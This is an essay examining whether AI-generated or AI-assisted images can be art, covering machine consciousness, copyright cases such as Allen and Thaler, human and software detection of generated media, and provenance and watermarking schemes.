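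Another problem for the argument is that a generator also selects among possibilities, for every pixel. If selecting counted as choosing, it would make far more choices than any painter. Chiang therefore has to mean choices that somebody makes for a reason, and then the number of choices no longer matters. Pope Francis made the same distinction in a remark quoted in *Antiqua et Nova*. He said that a machine "makes a technical choice among several possibilities", whereas human beings can decide in their hearts.

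Chiang makes a better argument later in the essay, where he compares a work of art to an apology. Millions of people have said "I'm sorry" before, but the words still matter if the speaker means them. ChatGPT can produce the same words, but it has nothing to be sorry about. On this view, a machine could become as inventive as Picasso without getting any closer to art, because it would still have nothing it wanted to tell anyone. But Chiang also writes that it is "not impossible" that programs will one day do anything a human being can, although he did not expect this within a few years.

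Whether a machine could gain agency depends on what agency means. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* describes systems that make multi-step plans, use tools and change course when something goes wrong. Such systems already have some agency if the word means pursuing a goal flexibly. But if it means being answerable for one's actions, the Vatican says that only humans qualify, because they act freely and accept the consequences. An engineer could build a machine that records its reasons and pays fines from its own account, but most people would still want to know whether the penalty mattered to it.

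### Experience

The encyclical is best read as treating the spark as a moral capacity that grows out of living with vulnerability and failure. A machine could gain this capacity only if it could have subjective experience. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a machine could, and there is no agreed test.

Functionalists think that it is possible. In their view, a mental state is defined by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state results from damage and leads to distress, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. Hilary Putnam, who helped develop the theory in the 1960s, pointed out that an octopus can presumably feel pain with a very different nervous system from ours. If the organization is what counts, silicon might do as well as flesh. (When *Antiqua et Nova* warns against a "functionalist perspective", it means valuing people for the work they can do, which is a separate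 idea.)

David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for this view in the 1990s. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace the neurons in a person's brain one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behavior never changes. If the person's experience faded along the way, they would still insist that a sunset was vivid red while barely experiencing the color. Chalmers found it very hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about their own mind, so he concluded that the experience would probably remain.

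Critics of this story reply that your saying the sunset was vivid would be no evidence that it was, because the surgeons chose chips that would make you say so either way. A chip may also be unable to do everything a neuron does. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Neurons have to keep themselves alive, and Seth thinks feeling begins with a body regulating itself to survive. If he is right, giving an image generator a robot body would do little to make it conscious. A robot can run out of power, but unlike a cell, it does not have to rebuild itself constantly to go on existing.

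John Searle remarked in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Functionalists answer that a computer simulation of addition really does add. They disagree about whether a simulation of experience would produce actual experience, and neither side has found a way to settle the question.

Asking a machine whether it has feelings doesn't settle the question either. A language model has learned from so much writing by people who were sad or afraid that it can describe those feelings well whether or not it has them. Its developers can also train it to deny having feelings, so a denial is equally poor evidence.

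Leo is probably right about today's image generators on nearly any theory, since few functionalists would say that a system that removes noise from pictures is organized in the right way to suffer. But his claim about all computational systems depends on the case against functionalism.

A conscious machine might still lack the spark, because Leo connects it with finitude. If a system's owner can restore it from a backup, it is unclear what the system could lose. Engineers could remove the backup and let the machine's mistakes do lasting damage. But giving a machine the spark this way would mean making something that can be hurt, and many people who hoped for better art would think the art did not justify that. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial suffering.

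### A gift from God

Catholic teaching adds an appeal to the soul, which neither Seth nor Chalmers needs for his argument. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* says that the human intellect and free will belong to the soul, which transcends the material world. The Church also teaches that God creates each soul directly. On this view, no engineer could give a machine a soul, however good the design.

Alan Turing considered this objection in 1950, in the paper that introduced his test for machine intelligence. He thought it limited God's power. If God can give a soul to a child, God could give one to a suitable machine, and the engineers would merely be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

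A Catholic can answer with *Antiqua et Nova*, which teaches that spirit and matter form a single nature and rejects the idea that the body is an outer shell with something intangible inside. For Aquinas, the soul is what makes a body alive. A computer is not a living body, so on this view it cannot have a soul. This makes the Catholic view more like Seth's than one might expect, and it leaves open what to think of an artificial organism that really was alive. Turing's point about God's power would be stronger in that case.

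John Paul II's spark, the artist's share in God's creative wisdom, is a gift in this sense. No experiment can test whether a machine has received it. Even if a generator painted better than Picasso, that would not show it had received the gift, since God's gifts are not measured by results. For the same reason, a believer can't cite a generator's clumsy pictures as evidence that the gift is absent. Someone who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept this version of the claim, but nothing AI developers achieve will refute it.

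## Is it art when a person uses the machine?

Leo XIV spoke to the artists about art and about what a machine generates, but not about anything in between, where much of the serious work that people make with AI falls. One person types a sentence and keeps the first picture, while another spends a spring photographing tulips to build a generator from the photographs. If art has to come from a person's act, as Leo's argument requires, we need to ask in each case which features of the work a person decided, and how.

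### From one prompt to six hundred

The U.S. Copyright Office tried a single prompt on Google's Gemini for *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), its report on which AI-assisted works American law protects. The prompt asked for a professional photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather. The resulting picture, reproduced in Sutton's *Artists can copyright works made using AI as an 'assistive tool'* (2025), more or less matches that description. But the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, color, size or pose, as Foley's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* points out. It also didn't specify the clothes under the robe or ask for the human hand that appears in the picture.

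At this end of the scale, the person only has an idea and puts it into words. A magazine editor who phones an illustrator and asks for a cat with a pipe does about as much, and nobody calls the editor the artist. The hand in the picture looks like a mistake, but nobody has in mind how it should look until somebody sees it and objects.

A person who uses the machine also acts by rejecting pictures. In 2022 Jason Allen won first place in the digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with Midjourney. It shows figures in long gowns in front of a huge, bright, round window. Allen told The New York Times, "A.I. won. Humans lost", which is a little hard to reconcile with his later claim to be the picture's author.

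In the resulting lawsuit, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how he worked. He entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four pictures, and he could ask for four variations on one he liked. Once he had a picture he considered acceptable, he enlarged it, corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another program. He said the prompts covered things like the type of scene, the tone, the composition and the period, but refused to reveal their wording because that might be like "explaining a magic trick".

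Six hundred attempts did not give Allen a great deal of control over the picture. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, nothing suggests that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. Allen could only accept or reject each picture as a whole. He learned from the attempts while the generator did not, so he was searching for a picture with an increasingly clear idea of what he wanted.

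Choosing among images is still a real act, and artists have built reputations on it. Robert Frank exposed some 27,000 frames of film on his travels across the United States and published 83 of them in *The Americans* (1958). Allen had a scene in mind against which he could judge the results, which partly meets the standard that Aquinas set for a builder. But Frank had stood in front of everything he photographed, while Allen chose the picture as a whole and doesn't claim to have specified how many people are in it, the colors of their dresses or where the light sources are. A viewer who admires the scene may reasonably credit Allen's taste, but nobody drew details such as the folds of a gown.

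### Painting over the result

Allen's corrections in Photoshop belong further along the scale, because he decided particular details himself. Even the official examining his application accepted that the corrections added "new creative authorship".

Many programs now allow something between the two methods. The user marks part of a generated picture and has the program replace only that part, following a new prompt. The Copyright Office thinks some pictures made this way will qualify for protection, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes. In the same month that the Office published its report, it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which shows a fractured face topped with a melted slice. Kent Keirsey made the picture with software from the company he runs, replacing about 35 regions one after another. For each replacement he was again asking and choosing, but he also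 decided where each thing went and kept what he had already done, rather like someone making a collage.

An artist can also start with a drawing and have the generator add color and texture. If the finished picture keeps the drawn outline, a crooked nose in it came from the artist. The drawing meets every standard the philosophers proposed for a person's act, and the generator's contribution is closer to that of a workshop assistant filling in a background.

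Where prompting falls on this scale can change with the model. The U.S. Copyright Office distinguishes Allen's case from the use of models released since early 2025, which let people revise a picture in ordinary language. If someone asks for the lamp to move left and the rest of the picture stays the same, six hundred requests can build on one another in a way that Allen's did not.

### Artists who make their own models

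In 2018 the British artist Anna Ridler photographed 10,000 tulips in the Netherlands and labeled the prints by hand. She then used the photographs to train a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. With it she made *Mosaic Virus*, a video of generated tulips opening and closing. The price of bitcoin controls how striped the petals are. Ridler named the work after the virus that produced the striped tulips Dutch speculators paid fortunes for in the 1630s.

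Leo's phrase "images created by others" is false of this work, because Ridler created the images the network learned from. She didn't draw the petals it generated, but she chose every flower in its training images and had a reason for the stripes and for their coming and going. Most of what a critic would want to discuss in *Mosaic Virus* comes from decisions she made before the network produced anything. If Leo's argument excluded this work, it would also have to exclude a good deal of conceptual art.

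The Berlin artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst did something similar with voices. For *The Call*, shown at London's Serpentine gallery in 2024, they wrote a book of songs and vocal exercises and recorded fifteen community choirs around Britain singing from it. They trained AI models on the recordings, and visitors could sing to one of the models and hear a choral response. Here the material did come from other people, who had agreed to provide it and knew what it was for. The artists treated the agreement, including who would control the recordings afterward, as part of the work.

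Few artists can go this far with the largest image generators, which need hundreds of millions of pictures. Artists usually take an existing model and train it a little more on their own work, so the model still relies on other people's images. The American painter David Salle has done this. He prints the output on canvas and paints over it in oils, so he paints both before and after the machine generates an image.

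### AI for one step

At the far end of the scale, a person makes the work and AI does one job in it. In 2023 the surviving Beatles released "Now and Then", using vocals John Lennon recorded on a home cassette in the 1970s. The piano on the tape was too loud for anyone to use the recording until software trained to recognize the sounds separated the voice from the piano. The voice is entirely Lennon's, so it would be very strange to say that the song lacks a human spark because software removed the piano.

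HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) lists other examples, such as making an actor look younger, correcting a singer's pitch and using a chatbot to brainstorm ideas for a song. The Office distinguishes between using AI as a tool and using it "as a stand-in for human creativity". The number of steps that involve AI doesn't decide which it is. A film can use AI in dozens of small places without any change in who made it, but if a novelist uses AI for just one step, writing the sentences, very little of the novel is the novelist's own work.

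Leo's second premise, that art comes from a person's act, therefore doesn't prevent most works on this scale from counting as art. His contrast between human art and "what a machine can generate" is strongest when someone accepts the first result. As artists decide more of a work themselves, less of it is machine-generated, and he can call it human art without changing his argument.

### AI artists in the Vatican's own pavilion

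The Vatican has already shown artists who work with AI. Its 2026 exhibition in Venice, *The Ear is the Eye of the Soul*, included Herndon and Dryhurst, according to the official list in La Biennale di Venezia's *Holy See* (2026). It is not clear whether their piece for Venice uses AI. One of the two curators, Ben Vickers, founded the Serpentine's department for art and technology (The Art Newspaper, 2026), so the curators almost certainly knew that the pair work with AI.

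The German filmmaker Alexander Kluge is a less certain case. His last work, an installation of films and images in twelve stations, was in the pavilion. An exhibition of his in Vienna the same year included "a screen with AI Art", according to a photo caption from the Academy of Fine Arts Vienna (2026). The caption doesn't identify who made the AI art, and the Venice installation shows no sign of AI.

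Leo thanked his audience for the pavilion, and Lee reports that several of them had contributed to it in recent years. The exhibition included two well-known AI artists, yet in the same address Leo distinguished human art from machine output. This is inconsistent only if he meant to exclude everyone who uses a generator, and nothing in the address requires that reading. The address would have been a good occasion to explain how the distinction applies to such artists.

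### The camera

Allen argued in court that using AI is no different from using a camera, as Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* recounts. The comparison is popular because critics once rejected photography in similar terms. In 1859, when photographers first exhibited alongside the annual Salon in Paris, the poet Charles Baudelaire called their trade the refuge of failed painters, "too ill-endowed or too lazy" to finish their studies. He was happy for photography to be a humble servant of the arts and sciences, like printing or shorthand, and to record ruins and assist astronomers. But he thought it would soon corrupt art altogether if people let it into the territory of the imagination.

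A French court ruled in 1862 that photographs could legally be works of art, and painters including Jean-Auguste-Dominique Ingres signed a protest. For decades afterward, ambitious photographers sought respect by making their prints look like paintings, with soft focus and visible brushwork. Alfred Stieglitz opened a gallery in New York in 1905 and showed photographs there, later alongside work by Picasso and Matisse. By the 1920s he and others preferred sharp pictures that no one could mistake for paintings. New York's Museum of Modern Art set up a photography department in 1940, eighty-one years after Baudelaire's review.

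The history of photography counts against the view that using a machine rules out art, but it doesn't show that everything a machine produces is art. Photography was accepted as art because people came to see how much a photographer decides. Pictures from passport booths and speed cameras are still not generally considered art.

The US Supreme Court made the same distinction in 1884, in a case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde. A printing company had copied the picture and argued that a photograph was a mechanical reproduction with no author. The court disagreed because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted. Those choices made Sarony the author, although, as one legal scholar has pointed out, he may not have operated the camera himself.

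Unlike Sarony, who arranged the things in front of the lens and could see them before anyone took the picture, a prompter describes things, and a description can fit many different pictures. The U.S. Copyright Office cites the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", from which Midjourney made twelve green pitchers with different shapes, shades and eyes. In another example, the prompt was for a happy white bunny with low ears, but in the four results some of the ears stick up, one bunny has only one ear, and not all of them look happy.

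Photographers don't control everything in their pictures either. William Henry Fox Talbot, one of the inventors of photography, remarked in the 1840s that photographers often discover details they hadn't noticed at the time, such as dates on buildings or posters on walls. But the details Talbot missed were still facts about a place where he had stood, whereas Midjourney fills in what its user leaves open from random noise and what the model learned in training. So even a careless photograph has a real subject, which a generated picture normally lacks.

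The comparison therefore supports Allen less than he hoped, but it supports Keirsey and Ridler quite well, because they could see what they were arranging.

### Are the developers the artists?

If the person using the machine did very little, perhaps its developers are the real authors. Leo's encyclical gives this idea some encouragement. In paragraph 111, which Mind Matters (2026) quotes, he tells AI developers that "technological innovation can represent human participation in the divine act of creation". He also compares them to artists. John Paul II similarly described the gift of painters and poets as a share in God's creative power.

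The passage readily allows a *generator* to have a human author, since engineers had it in mind, it could fail to match their intentions, and they can take credit if it works. It may even count as a product of art under Aquinas's definition, which covered shipbuilding. But the engineers participate in the pictures only as an organ builder participates in every piece played on the organ. No piece would sound without the builder, but the builder didn't compose any of them, and Midjourney's engineers never thought about an opera house with a round window. Leo also wrote "can represent", so the compliment depends on what developers make and why.

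A Catholic could therefore regard an image generator as an impressive work of human creativity and still hold that its pictures are not art, which is odd but consistent. This position fits most easily with artists like Ridler, who are also developers. She had both the generator and the tulips in mind, so nobody needs to trace the authorship back to another developer.

### Where courts draw the line

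The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the other extreme, a picture with no human author. He applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing his "Creativity Machine" as the author. He described the picture on the form as "Created autonomously by machine", according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, relying mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a widow or grandchildren can inherit some of the author's rights, which makes little sense if the author is a machine.

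Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had built and run the machine. The judges declined to consider this argument because he had given it up earlier in the case. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused "without comment" to hear his appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The ruling therefore stands, but the American courts have not said whether someone could be the author of a work by building and running the machine that made it.

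The Copyright Office's 2025 report covers cases less extreme than Thaler's. It concludes that prompts alone do not give people enough control to make them authors, at least with the technology then available. Repeating prompts doesn't help, because American copyright law protects what an author adds to a work, not the labor. People can own the parts they made themselves, such as a drawing still visible in the result, as well as a creative arrangement of generated material. The Office says it has registered thousands of works that people made with AI.

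The Office would probably have registered Allen's too, if he had agreed to exclude the original Midjourney image and claim only his changes to it. He refused and sued. In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he asked a federal court in Colorado in August 2025 to rule in his favor, and the Office asked it to rule against him in January 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling seems to have followed.

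The Office compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and turns down several attempts. The collector isn't the author, however long it takes. The comparison is strong, but it has the awkward consequence that, on the Office's view, nobody is the author of the image Allen commissioned from Midjourney, whereas a commissioned painting is the painter's work.

Italy put a similar rule into its AI law of September 2025. The law added the word "human" to the opening article of the country's copyright statute, which now protects works of the human intellect. Works made with the help of AI qualify if they result from the author's own intellectual work. Judges will have to decide how much work is enough.

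The Beijing Internet Court ruled differently in November 2023. A man named Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman with braided hair, and a blogger removed the watermark and published it with a poem. Li had entered a long list of things to include and another of things to avoid, then adjusted the settings and wording over several rounds. The court found that these choices reflected his taste and judgment, declared him the author and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. It rejected the idea that the model's developers could be the authors, because they had made a tool and had no intention of making this picture.

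The Beijing court and the US Copyright Office both look for a person's choices in the finished picture. The court found them in Li's prompts and settings, where the Office would probably have seen only ideas. Later Chinese rulings have been stricter. In 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, refused to protect Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because it found too little of the designer's own choice in them.

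### Control without a spark

Allen's lawyers argued that courts only ask whether a work contains "a spark of creativity". The phrase has a long history in American copyright law, where it sets a very low bar. The Supreme Court said in 1991 that a spark would do "no matter how crude, humble or obvious". The U.S. Copyright Office answered that it had refused to register Allen's picture because it contained a great deal that he didn't author, not because it lacked creativity. The question was who controlled the expression, meaning the particular shapes, colors and arrangement that make an idea visible.

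That test does not depend on merit, experience or conscience. Holiday snapshots and computer code pass it. An artist's wildflower garden in a Chicago park did not, because a court held that the garden owed its form to nature. In a case about a book that its readers attributed to celestial beings, another court held that copyright does not protect what divine beings create, but it did protect the human selection and arrangement of their supposed revelations.

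Leo's spark is an ability to recognize injustice, gained by living with weakness and failure, and a person can have it without controlling how a picture is made. Suppose the survivor of the bombed town can't paint. She types one sentence about her street into an image generator and keeps the first picture because the empty windows are right. She would not own the copyright, while an advertising artist who painted a cynical poster by hand would have complete control over it and own the copyright. Yet by Leo's account the survivor has the spark, and she may have recognized the injustice in the picture. Leo would have to decide whether the picture counts as her work because she knew what it showed, or as the machine's because the machine calculated it.

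## Can human art still be told from machine output?

People can argue about whether the survivor's generated picture is really hers only if they know a generator made it. Leo XIV told the artists that distinguishing human art from machine output is becoming urgent, but he didn't say how to do it, and his own argument makes it harder. If the difference lies in where a work came from, a human work and a generated one can look identical, and looking at them won't reveal which is which. Researchers can at least measure how often people can tell the difference by looking or listening.

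### Photographs

Most experiments use photographs instead of art, because the researchers are worried about fraud and fake news. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 people twenty portraits each and asked whether each one was real or made by AI. The portraits came from a pool of 70 real photographs, 70 pictures from ChatGPT-4o and 70 from Google's Imagen 3. Participants were right 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Older people did worse, especially on phones, where accuracy fell by about six percentage points for every ten years of age. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reuses the experiment's data, puts participants' accuracy at 89% for the Imagen portraits and 80% for those from ChatGPT.

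Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports a very different result from a similar test. The 165 participants tried to separate real photographs from Midjourney pictures and were right only 54% of the time. Pavão had deliberately chosen 120 hard cases, which probably explains much of the gap. Accuracy depends on the pictures as much as on the people. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), viewers recognized generated pictures 76% of the time overall, but the figure for individual pictures ranged from 32% to 99%. Someone who wants to deceive people can generate a hundred pictures and publish only the most convincing one.

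The largest test is Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz, reported in 2025. More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. They did best with portraits and worst with landscapes, so Kim and Kim's portraits may have been easy to judge. *Human vs. AI* (2024) cites two earlier experiments with average accuracies of 49% and 61%.

A generated photograph sometimes contains a mistake that proves a machine made it, such as a hand with six fingers, and then nearly everyone identifies it correctly. Real photographs rarely contain a detail that proves a camera took them, so viewers can hardly ever be sure, just by looking, that a picture wasn't generated. This is why no real photograph in *Characterizing Photorealism* was identified correctly more than 92% of the time.

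Training helps somewhat. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) reports that American intelligence analysts tested in 2024 were better at telling generated pictures from real ones after a half-hour lesson in which an expert went through 50 generated images and seven real ones. Working together may also help. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit forum where people post suspicious pictures and examine them together. These benefits may not last, since the lesson and the forum both depend on generators continuing to make recognizable mistakes.

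### Paintings and drawings

These results only partly apply to art. About two-thirds of the people in Kim and Kim's experiment said they had looked for a painting-like appearance, and on phones those who did scored slightly higher. That clue makes sense for a supposed photograph but is useless for a supposed painting. Anatomy is also a less reliable clue in art, because Picasso deliberately painted faces with both eyes on the same side, which would give away a fake photograph.

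In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander tested whether readers could tell human art from AI-generated art. He used fifty pictures, about half of them generated, in styles from Renaissance painting to digital illustration. The median score among around 11,000 readers was 60%. Professional artists did better, at 66%. Alexander had left out generated pictures with obvious flaws, which made the test harder than judging the pictures people usually see online.

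Anna Ha and colleagues at the University of Chicago found a larger advantage the same year. They collected human works in seven styles, had five generators produce counterparts, and showed both to three groups. Ordinary crowdworkers were right about 59% of the time and professional artists about 75%. Thirteen artists with experience in spotting machine output reached 83%, although they tended to mistake human work for machine output. Training as an artist evidently helps, perhaps because artists notice details, such as an odd fold in a sleeve, that a painter wouldn't include. But the generators in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and the artists' advantage may have shrunk since.

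*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake evidence in court, cites one experiment in which people recognized generated artworks with moderate accuracy. It also cites a large study across several countries in which people often did no better than chance at recognizing generated pictures, sound or text.

Experts who aren't expecting a trick can also mistake human work for machine output. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph in the AI category of an international competition. It showed a flamingo whose head was out of sight because it was scratching its belly. The jury gave the photograph third place, and the organizers disqualified it when he told them it was real.

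### Songs and poems

The best-known figure for music is that 97% of people can't tell AI-generated songs from human ones. It comes from a survey that the polling firm Ipsos conducted for the streaming service Deezer (2025). The 9,000 participants, in eight countries, heard three songs and had to say which were entirely AI-generated. Two were, and 97% "failed".

Deezer doesn't define failure. If it means getting at least one of the three songs wrong, someone who tossed a coin for each song would fail 87.5% of the time. A participant who judged two songs correctly would also have failed, so the 97% failure rate doesn't mean that 97% of the answers were wrong. The participants still did worse than coin tossers, probably because they took convincing AI songs for human ones. But the choice of songs could have had a large effect. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't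 tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the only human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) describes a more careful test, in which listeners heard one human song and one AI song and had to say which was which. When the experimenters paired songs at random, listeners did no better than guessing. They did better when the two songs were similar, presumably because differences in genre no longer distracted them from the voices and sound quality. But most people hear songs one at a time, without a similar human song for comparison.

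Poetry produced one of the few results below chance. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people poems by writers such as Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath, mixed with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, which was already an old model. Readers were right 46.6% of the time. They seem to have taken difficulty as a sign of a machine, although the human poems were the more difficult ones. Experience can reverse this result, at least for prose. In a 2025 study, Jenna Russell and colleagues asked five people who use chatbots heavily for writing to judge 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong only once. Unlike most readers of poetry in 2024, these five had long exposure to machine prose.

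### Software detectors

An image detector is usually a neural network that has learned from many human and generated examples to find regularities people can't see. For example, a generator that works on a compressed grid has to enlarge the result, which can leave a faint repeating pattern in the pixels, while a camera sensor leaves a different kind of noise. Text detectors often measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since people tend to choose more surprising words. Both kinds of detector measure how much a work resembles the examples they learned from, not whether anyone meant anything by it.

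Detection software can work very well under good conditions. In Ha and colleagues' study, the best commercial detector classified about 98% of pictures correctly, far better than ordinary viewers and also better than the thirteen experts. It missed about 3% of the AI-generated pictures and didn't label any human work as AI-generated. Several other detectors did much worse.

Results like this depend on which pictures the detector was trained on. In 2022 Riccardo Corvi and colleagues found that detectors trained on pictures from older adversarial networks often missed those from diffusion models, and that the resizing and compression typical of social networks made detection even less reliable. In 2024 Shilin Yan and colleagues tested nine published detectors on generated pictures that had fooled people, and the detectors classified nearly all of them as real. Developers can retrain a detector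 after each new generator comes out, but it will be weakest in the first weeks after the generator's release.

General-purpose AI models can now tell the difference too. *Frontier vision-language models* reports that the best of them beat young adults, the strongest human group, on Kim and Kim's portraits. However, the models' confidence was a less reliable guide to whether they were right than people's confidence was. This is a drawback for someone who asks a chatbot about a single picture and can judge the answer only by how confident it sounds.

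Text detectors have a worse record of mistaking human writing for machine output. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors classified 61% as machine-written. The writers had used simple, predictable words because those were the words they knew. Newer detectors are probably better, but they could still misclassify the work of anyone with a plain style.

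Six independent experts drafted the European Union's guidance on labeling, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that detectors of this kind were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the legal standard. Companies may offer them as an extra but can't rely on them alone.

### When the detector accuses someone

Even a good detector can be wrong about many of the works it flags. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine output and wrongly flags 5% of human work, and that 10% of the pictures sent to a competition are machine-made. Of 1,000 entries, 100 are machine-made, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 made by humans. So 45 of the 140 flagged entries, about a third, are human work.

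If m is the share of machine works, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, the share of flags that are wrong is (1−m)·f / ((1−m)·f + m·d). This share depends heavily on m. For the same detector, 84% of the flags are wrong if 1% of the entries are machine-made, but only about 9% are wrong if 34% are.

In November 2025, Deezer reported receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, 34% of its daily total, which implies roughly 97,000 other songs a day. If Deezer wrongly tagged 5% of those others as AI-generated, it would mislabel nearly 5,000 songs every day. Its actual error rate may be much lower, but even at 0.1% it would wrongly tag about a hundred a day. A platform can reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but it then lets more machine output through.

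In December 2022, the moderators of Reddit's largest art forum removed a painting by the illustrator Ben Moran and banned the artist, wrongly believing that the picture was AI-generated. Moran offered to show the working files. A moderator replied that it didn't matter, because the picture looked so much like AI, and suggested that Moran find a different style.

### Signed records

Instead of examining the work, a viewer could check a record of where it came from. The main technical standard for such records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft. It works like this:

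1. The program that makes or edits a picture writes a short statement saying, for example, which tool it is and whether AI was involved.
2. It puts the picture's data through a formula that produces a short code, called a hash. If anyone changes a single pixel, the formula gives a different hash.
3. It signs the statement and the hash with a secret key and stores the signed record in the file.
4. A viewer's software calculates the hash again and checks the signature with a matching public key. If both are correct, nobody has changed the picture or the statement since the program signed them.

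When another compatible program edits the picture, it adds a signed statement that refers to the earlier one, so a viewer could in principle trace an illustration from the first sketch to the magazine page.

The record is easy to lose because it is attached to the file rather than embedded in the image. A screenshot creates a new file without it. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that copying, reformatting or re-uploading can also remove it. Usually no one is trying to hide anything, since websites have long removed such data to save space and protect privacy. A missing record therefore doesn't show where a picture came from.

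A valid signature shows who made a statement and that it hasn't changed, but not that it is true. Even a true statement can mislead. A label with only two values, for example, doesn't fit works that people and machines make together. In 2024 Meta began labeling Instagram and Facebook pictures "Made with AI" if their metadata listed AI tools. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after small repairs in Photoshop, and within months Meta changed it to "AI info".

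### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the picture itself. In a simple version, a secret key assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of the million pixels in a 1,000 by 1,000 picture. The program makes each +1 pixel one step brighter and each −1 pixel one step darker on a scale of 256 steps, a change nobody will notice.

To check for the mark, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by that pixel's key value, and averages the products. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products almost cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the average will usually be within about 0.05 of zero (50 divided by the square root of a million). In a marked picture, the mark adds the same small positive amount at every pixel, so the average is close to 1. Chance will practically never produce an average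 that high, because it is twenty times the usual error.

Cropping the picture to 100 by 100 pixels leaves only 10,000 pixels and raises the usual error to 0.5. A result of 1 is then no longer remarkable, because an unmarked picture would reach it about one time in forty. Short texts have the same problem. A program can watermark text by using a secret key to nudge the choice of words, but a short message contains too few choices to show a pattern. For this reason, Bontcheva and colleagues exempt very short texts from watermarking and accept lower reliability for ordinary text.

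Google's SynthID replaces the random key with two neural networks. One adds a faint pattern to a picture, and the other learns to find that pattern even after someone crops, resizes or compresses the picture. Google said in 2025 that it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that people can remove several kinds of invisible watermark by adding noise to a picture and having a diffusion model, a type of image generator, clean it up. The picture looks almost unchanged. Their study came out before SynthID, which may resist this attack better. Stable Diffusion's developers included a watermark in the code they published in 2022, but anyone who ran the model on their own computer could delete the line that added it.

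Checking is also inconvenient because each company's watermark needs its own detector. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, points out that a viewer who suspects a picture is AI-generated has to try one detector after another. If none finds a watermark, a person may have made the picture, or it may have come from a generator the detectors don't cover.

### Certifying people instead

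All these methods mark only the machine's work. A viewer who wants assurance that a person made something might prefer a certificate for human work instead. Certifying human work makes more sense as machine output becomes more common, just as shops label organic vegetables and not the others.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. Writers who register a book and declare that they wrote the text themselves may put a logo on the cover. They may use spell-checkers and similar small aids. The Not By AI badge, which anyone can put on a website or a picture, is for work that is at least 90% made by people, although that share is hard to define for a painting. Both marks rely mainly on the maker's word, and the Guild can take action against a writer who lies only if someone discovers the lie.

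Camera makers have tried to use digital signatures so that viewers don't have to rely on the photographer's word. In 2023 Leica began selling the first camera that signs its photographs under the C2PA standard, and other companies followed. In 2025 a photographer showed that one of Nikon's cameras would sign a picture it had not taken if the user combined that picture with a new exposure. Nikon suspended its signing service and canceled the certificates. Even a flawless camera can certify only that light reached its sensor, so a person could still get a signed photograph of a generated picture by displaying it on a good screen and pointing the camera at it.

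Painters have older kinds of evidence, such as sketches, abandoned versions, and people who saw them at work. Those who draw on a tablet can save the layers or record the whole process. Age is also good evidence. Juicy Lucy's 1970 album doesn't need a certificate of human origin, and neither does any picture with a reliable date before about 2014, when neural networks began to generate recognizable images. New artists have no work that old, and they have the least reputation to support their claims.

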